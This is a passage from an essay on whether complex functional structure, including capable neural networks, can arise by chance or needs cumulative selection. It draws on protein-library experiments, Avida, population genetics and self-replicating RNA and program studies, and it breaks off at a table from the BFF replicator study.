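In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) make a more ambitious case for optimisation in lifeless systems. They argue that stars, minerals and organisms all evolve in the same general way. Many parts combine into many configurations, and those that are stable, or have some other advantage, persist. They call this selection for function, and count mere persistence as a function. In their main examples, each stage builds on the last. Stars turn hydrogen and helium into heavier elements,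 from which planets can form. About 20 minerals condensed around ageing stars, and later processes on Earth have brought the number to more than 5,900.

Before life began, the probabilities of different structures forming changed over time. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that stars made planets more likely and planets made the building blocks of RNA more likely. But these examples don't include a long-lasting star or mineral that produces slightly different versions of itself, with the longest-lasting versions producing more in turn. A rare configuration has to form before persistence can preserve it.

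### How rare is a useful protein?

Wong and colleagues measure the products of selection by their functional information. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines this as

$$I(E_x) = -\log_2 F(E_x)$$

where $x$ is some function, $E_x$ is a level of performance at it, and $F(E_x)$ is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. It is the measure from Yudkowsky's earlier essay, with the outcomes ranked by how well they do one particular job. The figure means nothing until someone names the job. An RNA molecule that speeds up one reaction may have many bits of functional information for that reaction and none for any other.

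One of the paper's examples is a ten-letter message that tells the fire brigade roughly where a fire is. "FIREONMAIN" would work, and so would some misspellings, perhaps 1,000 strings in all. There are $26^{10}$ possible strings, so the functional information is about 37 bits (the paper gives 36). If only one string worked, it would be 47 bits.

Chance produces some functions surprisingly often. The paper also describes random programs for Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and evolve. About one in 1,000 of those with around 100 instructions could perform at least one logical or arithmetical operation, which corresponds to only about 10 bits. But better performance can quickly become rare. Among RNA molecules that bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells, those that bind ten times as strongly are about 1,000 times rarer, a difference of about 10 bits.

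Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched for proteins that bind ATP in a library of $6 \times 10^{12}$ proteins, each containing 80 amino acids in random order (*Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, 2001). They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) describes eight rounds in which they kept the proteins that stuck to a column containing ATP and made more of them. By the end, 6.2 percent of the library bound to the column. The experiment yielded four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to each other or to any protein then known in nature.

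The experiment used selection, but the eight rounds served mainly to find rare proteins already in the random library. Keefe and Szostak later introduced mutations and selected again, which raised the share to 34 percent. They estimated that about one in $10^{11}$ random chains has a function of this kind, which corresponds to about 37 bits. Even if the four proteins were the only binders in the library, the figure would be about 40 bits. Chance can easily produce such a protein, since $10^{11}$ chains of this length weigh about 1.5 billionths of a gram. In a similar experiment, described in *The use of mRNA display to select high-affinity protein-binding peptides*, Wilson, Keefe and Szostak (2001) found 20 different binders for the protein streptavidin among about $10^{13}$ random chains.

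These results show that a common way of calculating the odds of getting an ATP-binding protein by chance is wrong, because it counts only one of the many chains that would work. There are $20^{80}$, or about $10^{104}$, possible chains of 80 amino acids, so the chance of drawing one particular ATP-binding protein is 1 in $10^{104}$, or 346 bits. But on Keefe and Szostak's estimate, about $10^{93}$ of these chains would bind ATP.

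The estimate may be too generous. Brem points out that the binders from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to hold on to ATP, so $10^{11}$ chains without RNA might not include one that works. One of the selected proteins bound ATP tightly and specifically, but according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, it needed a high concentration of ATP to stay folded and dissolved. Szostak himself says in *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, that "getting function from randomness is hard".

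Binding one molecule is a modest task. Suppose a machine needs ten different parts, each as rare as an ATP binder, and does nothing unless it has all ten. The chance of drawing all ten at once is 1 in $(10^{11})^{10} = 10^{110}$, or about 365 bits. Even if every atom in the observable universe made $10^{15}$ draws a second, the expected wait would be about 30 million years. Chance can produce a single part quite easily, but the accidental-cluster view of AI needs several parts to arise together. How improbable that is depends on how rare the parts are in a neural network, which nobody has measured.

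### Drawing a neural network at random

The closest available measurement concerns whole networks. Before training begins, programmers usually fill in a network's weights at random. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, ask how likely such a draw is to produce a network that already behaves like a particular trained one. Their largest example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate the chance at about

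$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}}$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. This is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Scherlis and Belrose compare it to correctly guessing a specific atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

A language model gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Scherlis and Belrose compare two models by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A network counts as a match for Pythia if the average divergence is below 0.01 nats on a sample of about 11,000 words and word pieces. (A nat is a unit like the bit but with natural logarithms, and 0.01 nats is about 0.014 bits.)

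Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of the region around Pythia's weights in which networks still match it, because nobody could check such a figure by drawing networks at random until one matched. They start from the trained weights, move in a straight line in a random direction, and find how far they can go before the divergence reaches 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the region's size. They then weight each part of the region by how likely the initial random draw is to land there, which turns the size into a probability.

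The method is much less reliable for a network than for an island because a network has far more dimensions. An island's area depends on the square of the distances to its shore, but the volume of a region with 31 million dimensions depends on the distances raised to the power of 31 million. A direction that is 1 percent longer than another therefore contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much volume. A few unusually long directions can account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. To reduce this problem, Scherlis and Belrose use information that the training algorithm already keeps about which weights can change without much effect. They sample the corresponding directions more often, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

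This raises the estimates, but the researchers say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the truth. They can show that a large overestimate is very unlikely, because the chance that the method overestimates the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most 1 in $10^m$. The true chance of drawing a match for Pythia is therefore probably higher than their figure, and perhaps enormously higher. The figure also covers only the region that can be reached in a straight line from Pythia's weights without losing the match. It leaves out networks elsewhere that behave identically, such as those made by renumbering the units in one of Pythia's layers.

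The figure reflects the chance of drawing a network whose predictions closely match Pythia's, not the chance of drawing any capable network. A network that predicted text much better than Pythia would count as a miss. Specifying one exact protein chain takes 346 bits, but specifying any chain that binds ATP takes only about 37, and there may be a similar gap here. All the networks in Pythia's region perform nearly as well as it does, so the functional information for that level of performance is at most about 1.2 billion bits and could be far less.

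On very simple tasks, random draws do work. Scherlis and Belrose cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues with a method called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until a network fits its training data well enough. The resulting networks coped with new data about as well as networks trained in the usual way. (Guessing at random near weights that training has already found is a different matter, because it starts from a success.)

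Random draws may also favour some behaviours over others. Scherlis and Belrose gave an image classifier extra training to do badly on certain images outside its normal training set. It still did well on its training data, but its region of weight space was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier. If this holds more widely, a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data would favour those that also handle new data well.

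### Why our own existence is weak evidence

One might object to these calculations that intelligence did arise on Earth, so it can't be that improbable. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have made a similar argument for the feasibility of human-level AI. They reason that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers probably can too.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the first step is weak. They compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", evolution can reach human-level intelligence by a smooth path of small improvements, and does so on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", it takes such extraordinary luck that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life gets there. Under either hypothesis, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where intelligence arose. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for there being an observer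 limit what observers can find. (Hard Intelligence does need an unimaginably large universe if anyone is to be there at all.)

How weak the evidence is depends on an unsettled question about reasoning from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. The self-sampling assumption is that each person should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class, such as all humans. People who know only the set-up should then think heads and tails equally likely, because people would exist either way. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, so the same people should think tails 100 times as likely as heads.

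Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved does not by itself favour Non-hard Intelligence. Under self-indication, it multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable. Self-indication would also make anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us become certain of it.

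Observers can learn more about how much luck evolution needed from events that weren't necessary for their own existence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved complex learning and tool use separately from humans. Humans could have existed without this happening, so the intelligence of these animals makes it less likely that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly capable brains took extreme luck. The nervous system itself may still have taken extreme luck, because all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor.

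The timing of evolution also gives a rough limit on the number of lucky steps. Suppose $n$ steps must happen in order, and each is so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all $n$ by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that complete them within the habitable period $T$, the fraction that have finished by time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. For seven steps, $(4.5/5.6)^7$ is about 0.22, close to the 21 percent that Robin Hanson calculated. For 100 steps, it is about 3 in 10 billion.

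The model assumes that the chance of each step stays constant and that extinctions never undo a step. We also can't infer from the timing how improbable each step was, because on planets where every step occurs, very hard steps take about as long as moderately hard ones. Human evolution may well have depended on a few extremely unlikely steps, but it is hard to see how it could have depended on hundreds and still produced humans with a billion years to spare.

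## How selection accumulates improbable structure

Finding a part as rare as an ATP-binding protein takes about $10^{11}$ random draws. A machine that needs ten such parts would take about $10^{110}$ draws if all ten had to appear together. But if each part is useful as soon as it appears, and descendants inherit it, the parts can be found one after another in about $10^{12}$ draws. The total is much smaller because the draws needed for each part are added rather than multiplied. Natural selection can keep partial successes in this way because each generation starts from the survivors of the last.

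### One round of selection

Copying errors give the bacteria in a population slightly different genes. Some bacteria happen to have an enzyme that digests a sugar faster, so they divide sooner. Their offspring inherit the enzyme, which makes it more common in the next generation.

The replicator equation describes how quickly a population changes in this way. If $p_i$ is the share of variant $i$ and $f_i$ is its fitness, then

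$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = (f_i - \bar f)\,p_i, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j f_j p_j$$

where $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population. A variant that is fitter than average becomes more common, and it raises the average as it spreads. (The same equation describes a simple form of policy-gradient learning, a way of training AI systems.)

With only two variants, the ratio of their shares changes by a constant factor in each generation. Take a variant with a 1 percent advantage that starts as one in a million. It draws level with its rival after $t$ generations, where $10^{-6} \times 1.01^t = 1$, so

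$$t = \frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}390$$

Halfway through this period it is still only one in a thousand of the population, but by generation 1,850 it is 99 percent. 1,390 generations is 19 days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, and about 35,000 years for humans. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* points out that the time is inversely proportional to the fitness difference, so an advantage of 0.1 percent would take about ten times as long.

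The equation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. In real populations, some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance, which biologists call genetic drift, so the fitter variant doesn't always win. A new mutation is especially vulnerable because it starts as a single copy. If each copy leaves 1.01 copies on average, with the usual random spread, the line dies out about 98 percent of the time. A mutation this helpful must therefore arise about 50 times, on average, before it gets established.

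The equation also has no term for mutation. A variant whose share is zero stays at zero, so differential copying alone can only change the shares of variants that already exist. Building anything new requires mutation to keep producing variants of those that selection has already favoured.

### Dawkins's phrase

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins compared two ways of typing a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which could be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are $27^{28}$ possible strings, or about $10^{40}$. One of the two ways, single-step search, draws a complete new string each time. A computer testing 10 million strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried about $4 \times 10^{24}$, and would almost certainly not have found the line.

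Dawkins's program used cumulative selection instead. It started with a random string, made many copies with occasional random errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, and repeated the process with that copy. In one run the string was "METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL" by generation 30 and matched the target by generation 43. Even with 1,000 copies per generation, the program would have tested only 43,000 strings. Cumulative selection is fast because it can keep a correct letter while other letters are still wrong.

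Dawkins admitted that the comparison is misleading in one important way. The program judges each string by its resemblance to a distant target chosen beforehand, and evolution has no such target. In nature, the only test is whether an organism survives and reproduces in its present surroundings. Selection therefore favours a half-finished wing only if it is already useful, either for flying poorly or for something else. Dawkins later described programs that evolved spider webs, scoring each web by the number of flies it caught without specifying what it should look like. They produced a range of webs like those found in nature.

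The phrase program also has a less obvious advantage. Every correct letter raises the score whatever the other letters are, so there is a path of small improvements to the target from every possible string. Removing the target doesn't guarantee that such a path exists, because that depends on the structure that has to evolve.

### The Avida experiment

In their 2003 paper *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested what happens when the path is there and when it is missing. They used Avida, the simulated world of self-copying programs from the previous section. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition. Avida's programs copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time, so they evolve rather than merely imitate evolution.

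Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that had 50 instructions. Fifteen of these copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors changed, inserted or deleted an instruction roughly once in every four or five copies. A program ran faster, and so copied itself sooner, if it performed any of nine logical operations on the numbers it received. The two easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

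Of 50 populations that could earn all nine rewards, 23 evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, even though they tested more programs. They averaged 21.5 million different programs each, about 1.1 billion in total, against 12.2 million each in the populations with all the rewards.

Because Avida records every birth, the researchers could trace the ancestry of a successful program. In one population, EQU first appeared 111 mutational steps after the ancestor. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Of those 35, 8 came from the ancestor and 26 had appeared in earlier steps, so a single mutation completed the set. Getting all 35 at once would happen about once in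 $3 \times 10^{49}$ random draws. Of the 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations.

No particular simpler operation had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and his team removed the rewards for one or two simpler operations at a time and ran ten populations for each of the 36 combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations. The routes to EQU also varied in length, from 51 steps to 721.

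Lenski and colleagues chose an operation that could be built from simpler operations, and they rewarded those too. One might object that this biased the experiment towards success. They reply that evolutionary theory requires these conditions, which is fair, but it limits what the experiment can establish. It shows that blind selection can build an intricate mechanism if simpler versions or components are useful, and that it may fail completely if they aren't. Showing that the early stages of an eye or a brain were useful requires evidence about eyes and brains.

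### How much information selection can add

Selection works by removing some variants, so the fraction it removes limits how much it can achieve. Deaths unrelated to genes contribute nothing. If the better half of offspring always survives to breed, selection provides at most one bit of information per generation, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. If one in ten survives, the limit is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

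Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, make this exact. They compare the probability $\psi(u)$ of each outcome $u$ under selection with its probability $\varphi(u)$ in an otherwise identical population without selection. The information that selection has accumulated is the KL divergence between the two:

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u) \log_2 \frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

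If selection fixes the DNA letter at $n$ positions and leaves the rest random, $D$ is $2n$ bits, because each position has four possible letters. The outcome $u$ can be a set of traits, a genome or the state of a whole population. $D$ is never larger for the traits than for the genome, or for the genome than for the population.

The cost of selection in one generation is

$$C = \sum_g p_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

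where $p_g$ is the share of genotype $g$ and $w_g$ is its fitness divided by the average. If all but a fraction $f$ of the population dies without offspring, the survivors have a relative fitness of $1/f$, and $C$ is $\log_2(1/f)$, the limit in the simple cases above. Motoo Kimura in 1961 and Robert Worden in 1995 concluded that selection can't accumulate more than $C$ bits per generation.

Selection can accumulate favourable genes faster when organisms reproduce sexually. In a 2003 model by the physicist David MacKay, a population that varies only by mutation gains about one favourable gene per generation, while one that mixes its parents' genes can gain a number proportional to the square root of the number of genes. Suppose that each of 10,000 genes has a good and a bad version, in random combinations. Individuals then have 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50.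 Breeding from the better half raises the average by about 40, and mixing the parents' genes restores most of the variation for the next generation.

MacKay's count isn't directly comparable with $D$. Raising each gene from a 50 percent chance of being good to 50.4 percent is a gain of 40 genes, but it adds only about half a bit to $D$, because chance produces individuals that good quite often. The general limit that Hledík and colleagues prove for $D$ is

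$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C \rangle$$

for a population of size $N$, where $\langle C \rangle$ is the expected cost. The factor $k$ is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents. The limit is larger than Kimura's by a factor of about $N$, because each generation involves choosing $N$ parents (or $2N$), and selection can slightly bias every choice.

Only weak selection comes close to this limit. In a population of 1,024, a new gene has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over by drift alone, so making it certain to take over adds 10 bits. Selection can do this in a single generation if only the gene's one carrier reproduces, but that also takes 10 bits of selection, so the population gains nothing beyond Kimura's limit. Much of the effect of strong selection is on how fast a gene spreads, whereas weak selection over many generations mostly affects whether it spreads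 at all.

For a population of 10,000 sexual organisms with a cost of 0.03 bits, the new limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, while Kimura's limit would allow only 30,000 bits in total. Hledík and his co-authors don't think this happened, since some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction would have undone earlier gains. But the calculation undermines the argument that selection is too slow to have produced complex organisms.

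### Selection as an imperfect demon

Christoph Adami, one of the Avida researchers, has compared selection with Maxwell's demon, the imaginary doorkeeper that lets gas molecules through in only one direction. His review *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) treats genes as a physical store of information. A mutation can increase or reduce the information a genome contains about its environment, and most mutations that matter reduce it. In a 2000 paper, Adami and two colleagues argued that selection lets the increases through and blocks the losses, so that information tends to increase in a fixed environment.

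In *Falling Into Place* (2012), the anthropologist John Tooby makes much the same point without the demon. In his account, selection is a ratchet because harmful copying errors disappear and helpful ones spread. Selection affects only the order that makes a difference to copying, which explains why the order in organisms is mostly useful. The second law leaves that question open.

Maxwell's demon has to inspect each molecule before opening the door, whereas natural selection tests a mutation only by how many offspring its carriers leave. This test is unreliable because genetic drift sometimes lets a harmful mutation spread and often eliminates a helpful one.

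Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, found an exact way to describe the balance between selection and drift. Their result applies when mutations are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives, so that nearly everyone has the same genotype at any given time. Suppose that genotype b is $r$ times as fit as genotype a. In a simple model where one individual dies and another reproduces at each step, a single b takes over a population of a's $r^{N-1}$ times as often as a single a takes over a population of b's. If mutation is equally common in both directions, the population will spend $r^{N-1}$ times as long at b. In general, the long-run probability of genotype $g$ is

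$$p(g) = \frac{1}{Z} e^{\nu F(g)}$$

where $F$ is the logarithm of fitness, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\nu$ is roughly the population size ($N-1$ in this model). Physicists use the same formula for the states of a system in contact with a heat bath. As *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains, the logarithm of fitness corresponds to minus the energy, and population size to the inverse of temperature.

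If $\Omega$ different sequences produce the same trait, the probability of the trait is proportional to $\Omega e^{\nu F}$. The population therefore tends towards traits with a high value of

$$F + \frac{\ln \Omega}{\nu}$$

which is the free fitness. The first term favours traits that help in reproduction, and the second favours traits that many sequences can produce. Selection concentrates the population on a few good sequences, while drift spreads it over the many mediocre ones.

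Suppose one sequence gives a 1 percent advantage over a million others. With 500 individuals, the population has the best sequence about one seven-thousandth of the time. With 5,000, it has the best sequence almost all the time. The two terms balance at about 1,390 individuals, where the population has the best sequence about half the time.

Something similar happens to the short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to switch genes on and off. A few sequences bind the protein well, and exponentially more bind it less well. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* describes how small populations evolve a compromise between how well a sequence binds and how many sequences bind that well.

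The analogy is fairly idealised. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* compares Sella and Hirsh's model, which ignores interactions between mutations, to an ideal gas, which ignores forces between molecules. It also questions equating population size with inverse temperature. The general lesson doesn't depend on these details. A structure has to be useful enough to make up for its rarity, and how useful it must be depends on the size of the population.

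### Where selection fails

Copying errors supply the variation that selection needs, but too many of them destroy what it has already built. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Take a molecule of $L$ units that makes $\sigma$ copies for every one that its competitors make, and let $\mu$ be the chance of an error at each unit. A copy is perfect with probability $(1-\mu)^L$, or about $e^{-\mu L}$. The molecule can hold its place only if it makes perfect copies faster than its competitors reproduce, so

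$$\sigma e^{-\mu L} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{\mu}$$

With an error rate of 1 percent, the longest sustainable molecule has 230 units given a tenfold advantage, and only 69 given a twofold advantage. Below this error threshold, the population is what Eigen called a quasispecies, which *Quasi-Equilibrium States and Phase Transitions in Biological Evolution* describes as a set of closely related sequences dominated by one or a few master copies. Above the threshold, the master copy disappears among its mutants, even though it is still the fittest sequence.

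Only units where an error does harm count towards $L$, so a genome can be much longer than the limit if errors in most of it are harmless. Sex can also relax the limit by spreading information thinly over many genes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, where the good version of each gene gave a 1 percent advantage. Selection maintained 88 bits of information with very little variation in fitness. Each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit and looked almost random by itself.

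Selection can also fail because of the way genes interact. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which similar genotypes lie close together and fitter ones are higher up. Selection moves a population uphill, but if the landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks, the population may get stuck on a low peak because every small change leads down. Suppose that a better peak is two mutations away, that each mutation is harmful without the other, and that each arises once in 100 million copies. In a population of a billion, both would arise together in the same individual about once in 10 million generations. If three mutations had to arise together, the wait would be about $10^{15}$ generations. Selection doesn't favour the steps between one useful stage and the next, so crossing that gap depends on chance.

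Populations sometimes cross a fitness valley one mutation at a time. In 3 of the 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU, the operation depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier. In the population whose ancestry the researchers traced in detail, that mutation disabled a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that completed EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU stopped working.

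Some searches take too long even for an enormous population. Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2014 that the time a population needs to find a new function can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. If the time doubled with each added unit, a search over a sequence of 100 units would take about $10^{30}$ generations. They also found that the time grows much more slowly if some process, such as gene duplication, keeps providing new starting points only a few mutations from the target.

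Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that a single peak with no valleys doesn't guarantee that a population will reach the top either. In some such landscapes, every step leads uphill towards the peak, but the path winds so much that its length grows exponentially with the number of genes. The population keeps improving but doesn't reach the peak in any realistic amount of time.

Both results concern the worst case, and don't establish how common such landscapes are in nature. They are also a stronger objection to the claim that organisms are optimal than to the claim that selection produced them. A population that never reaches a fitness peak may still be very well adapted, and an animal can be goal-directed without being optimal.

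### The conditions for beating chance

Selection does better than random draws only if the copying error rate stays below the error threshold. Advantages also have to be large enough to overcome drift. In a population of 10,000, an advantage much smaller than one part in 10,000 hardly affects whether a variant spreads. Finally, the variant has to remain advantageous for as long as it takes to spread, which was 1,390 generations in the example with a 1 percent advantage.

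If copying, population size and environment all allow it, the remaining question is how large the steps are. A result of $k$ bits takes about $2^k$ draws by chance alone. If selection can reach it in $m$ equal steps, each useful when it appears and preserved afterwards, the number of draws falls to about

$$m \times 2^{k/m}$$

A 1,000-bit result would take about $10^{301}$ draws in a single step, $10^{31}$ in ten steps of 100 bits each, and 100,000 in a hundred steps of 10 bits each.

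The accidental-cluster view of AI therefore depends partly on whether an incomplete planner is useful. If a rough model of the world or a crude search already improves a system's score, the parts of a planner can accumulate separately, as the parts of EQU did. If the score doesn't improve until every part is present, the system resembles the 50 Avida populations that earned nothing for the simpler operations, none of which evolved EQU.

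## How selection can begin where there was none

Every population in the Avida experiment started from a self-copying program that the researchers had written, but nobody wrote an ancestor for life in nature. Natural selection needs things that copy themselves with heritable errors, so it can't explain where the first of them came from. Appealing to an earlier round of selection raises the same question, because that round would also have needed something that could already copy itself.

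The regress has to end in a process other than natural selection. A chance event may have produced a self-copying molecule, or the molecules in a mixture may have happened to make more of each other. Some scientists also propose that a weaker kind of selection operates before there is any copying.

### A lucky template

The most popular theories begin with a template molecule such as RNA. An RNA strand is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, each of which pairs mainly with one other kind. When loose nucleotides line up along a strand and join together, they form its complement, and copying the complement gives back the original sequence. Some RNA strands, called ribozymes, also speed up chemical reactions. A ribozyme that could copy any RNA strand, including strands with its own sequence, might be enough to start natural selection.

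Most known ribozymes that copy RNA have about 150 to 300 nucleotides, far more than chemists have seen join up without enzymes. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a shorter one. The researchers made about 12 trillion RNA strands, each with a random stretch of 20 to 40 nucleotides, and ran 11 rounds of selection for strands that could copy a template. They mutated the three unrelated ribozymes this yielded, ran seven more rounds and trimmed the best result to 45 nucleotides. The resulting ribozyme, QT45, works in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C, where it joins ready-made, energy-rich groups of three nucleotides.

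To replicate, the ribozyme QT45 must make its complement and then use the complement to make another QT45. It can do both, but very slowly. After 72 days the yield was 0.24 percent for the complement and 0.17 percent for the new QT45. The two reactions ran separately, and the second also needed a ready-made piece of six nucleotides, because QT45 otherwise sticks to its own complement and blocks the copying.

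This isn't yet self-sustaining replication. Under the team's standard conditions, half of the ribozyme breaks down in about 117 days, so roughly a third would be lost while it made those few copies. QT45 also makes too many errors, getting only 94.1 percent of nucleotides right when it copies itself into its complement. By Eigen's formula from the previous section, a molecule of 45 units with that error rate must make about 14 copies for every one its competitors make. At 97.4 percent accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached, about three would be enough. In a more detailed population model by Gianni and colleagues, working variants would make up less than 0.5 percent of the population at the present accuracy and about 12 percent at the higher accuracy. *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues, 2026) reports that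 no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single nucleotides.

The new result improves the estimated odds. Gianni and colleagues put the share of random strands that fold and work like QT45 at $9.5 \times 10^{-17}$, or about 53 bits, compared with 100 bits for the first replicator in Yudkowsky's arithmetic. Finding one would take about $10^{16}$ random strands on average, which at 45 nucleotides each weigh about a quarter of a milligram. Ribozymes that copy RNA in some other way may be more common still. The 12 trillion strands searched had only about one chance in 900 of containing a QT fold, yet the search found three different ribozymes. If that wasn't luck, about one random strand in 4 trillion can copy RNA in some way, which is 42 bits. However, these early versions worked with the template tethered to them and needed further evolution to work well.

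The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, the team's institute, presents the discovery in *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* as support for the spontaneous emergence of self-replicating RNA. This is reasonable as far as the catalyst is concerned. But a ribozyme has to fold to work and unfold to serve as a template, so one molecule has to copy another. A lone QT45 among random strands would mostly copy its unrelated neighbours. The 53 bits don't include the chance of a suitable partner nearby or the supply of energy-rich building blocks, and nobody knows how many bits those would add.

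### Molecules that make one another

A group of molecules can copy itself even if none of its members can do so alone. Suppose molecule A speeds up the formation of B, B speeds up the formation of C, and C speeds up the formation of A. All three will become more common for as long as the raw materials last. Such a closed loop is called an autocatalytic set. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman for the claim that these sets arise inevitably once a mixture contains enough distinct catalysts.

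The number of kinds of molecule matters because each new kind is a possible catalyst for all the others. Suppose each kind has a one-in-a-million chance of speeding up the formation of any given other kind. In a mixture of 1,000 kinds, a molecule has about one chance in 1,000 of having a catalyst, and a closed loop is very unlikely. In a mixture of 10 million kinds, each molecule has about ten catalysts, and closed loops are almost certain. On these assumptions, an autocatalytic set is much more likely to form by chance than a particular template is.

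However, a set that makes more of itself doesn't necessarily pass on variations. Walter Fontana simulated a population of small mathematical functions that act on one another. When function $f$ meets function $g$, the result $f(g)$ joins the population and replaces another function. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Two identity functions that meet produce a third, so they spread well. But every copy is the same, so selection has no differences to act on. Evolution can begin only when different sets compete and pass on their differences.

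### Random programs that begin to copy themselves

*Computational Life* mainly reports an experiment with a population of random computer programs, usually 131,072 of them, each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte can have any of 256 values, and ten of these are instructions in a very simple language called BFF. The instructions can move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, or copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's. The other values do nothing.

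In each round, or epoch, the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end, runs the combined program for up to 8,192 steps and then splits it back into two. Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. No fitness function scores the programs or rewards them for any task. But if a program writes a copy of itself over its partner, there are then two copies, which can do the same to other programs.

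To detect takeovers by self-replicators, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compressed the whole population, since many copies of one string compress to a small size. Self-replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. In one run they traced byte by byte, the first self-replicator appeared after about 2,350 epochs.

The researchers ran several controls to find out where the replicators came from. If the random starting programs already included replicators, takeovers should happen early, but replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the researchers planted a single hand-written replicator at the start, it took over within that time in 22 percent of runs. Random mutation, which normally changed 0.024 percent of bytes, wasn't necessary. With mutation off and a fixed sequence of pairings, replicators still took over in about half the runs. The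 researchers therefore concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

The programming language made a large difference. In a version of Forth, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs, probably because a single byte can copy itself in that language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no replicator appeared in billions of executions, although planted ones spread easily. The shortest replicator the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in a modified version of it. They suspect that length is an important reason why none appeared, but probably not the only one.

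Two years later, members of the same Google team revised the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs for self-replication instead of waiting for a takeover. Their test joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, moves the supposed copy to the front, adds new random bytes and repeats this until there have been five runs. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably come through. Using mainly another variant of BFF, they counted how many programs they had to test before finding the first replicator:

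| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Programs that run and overwrite one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that running programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
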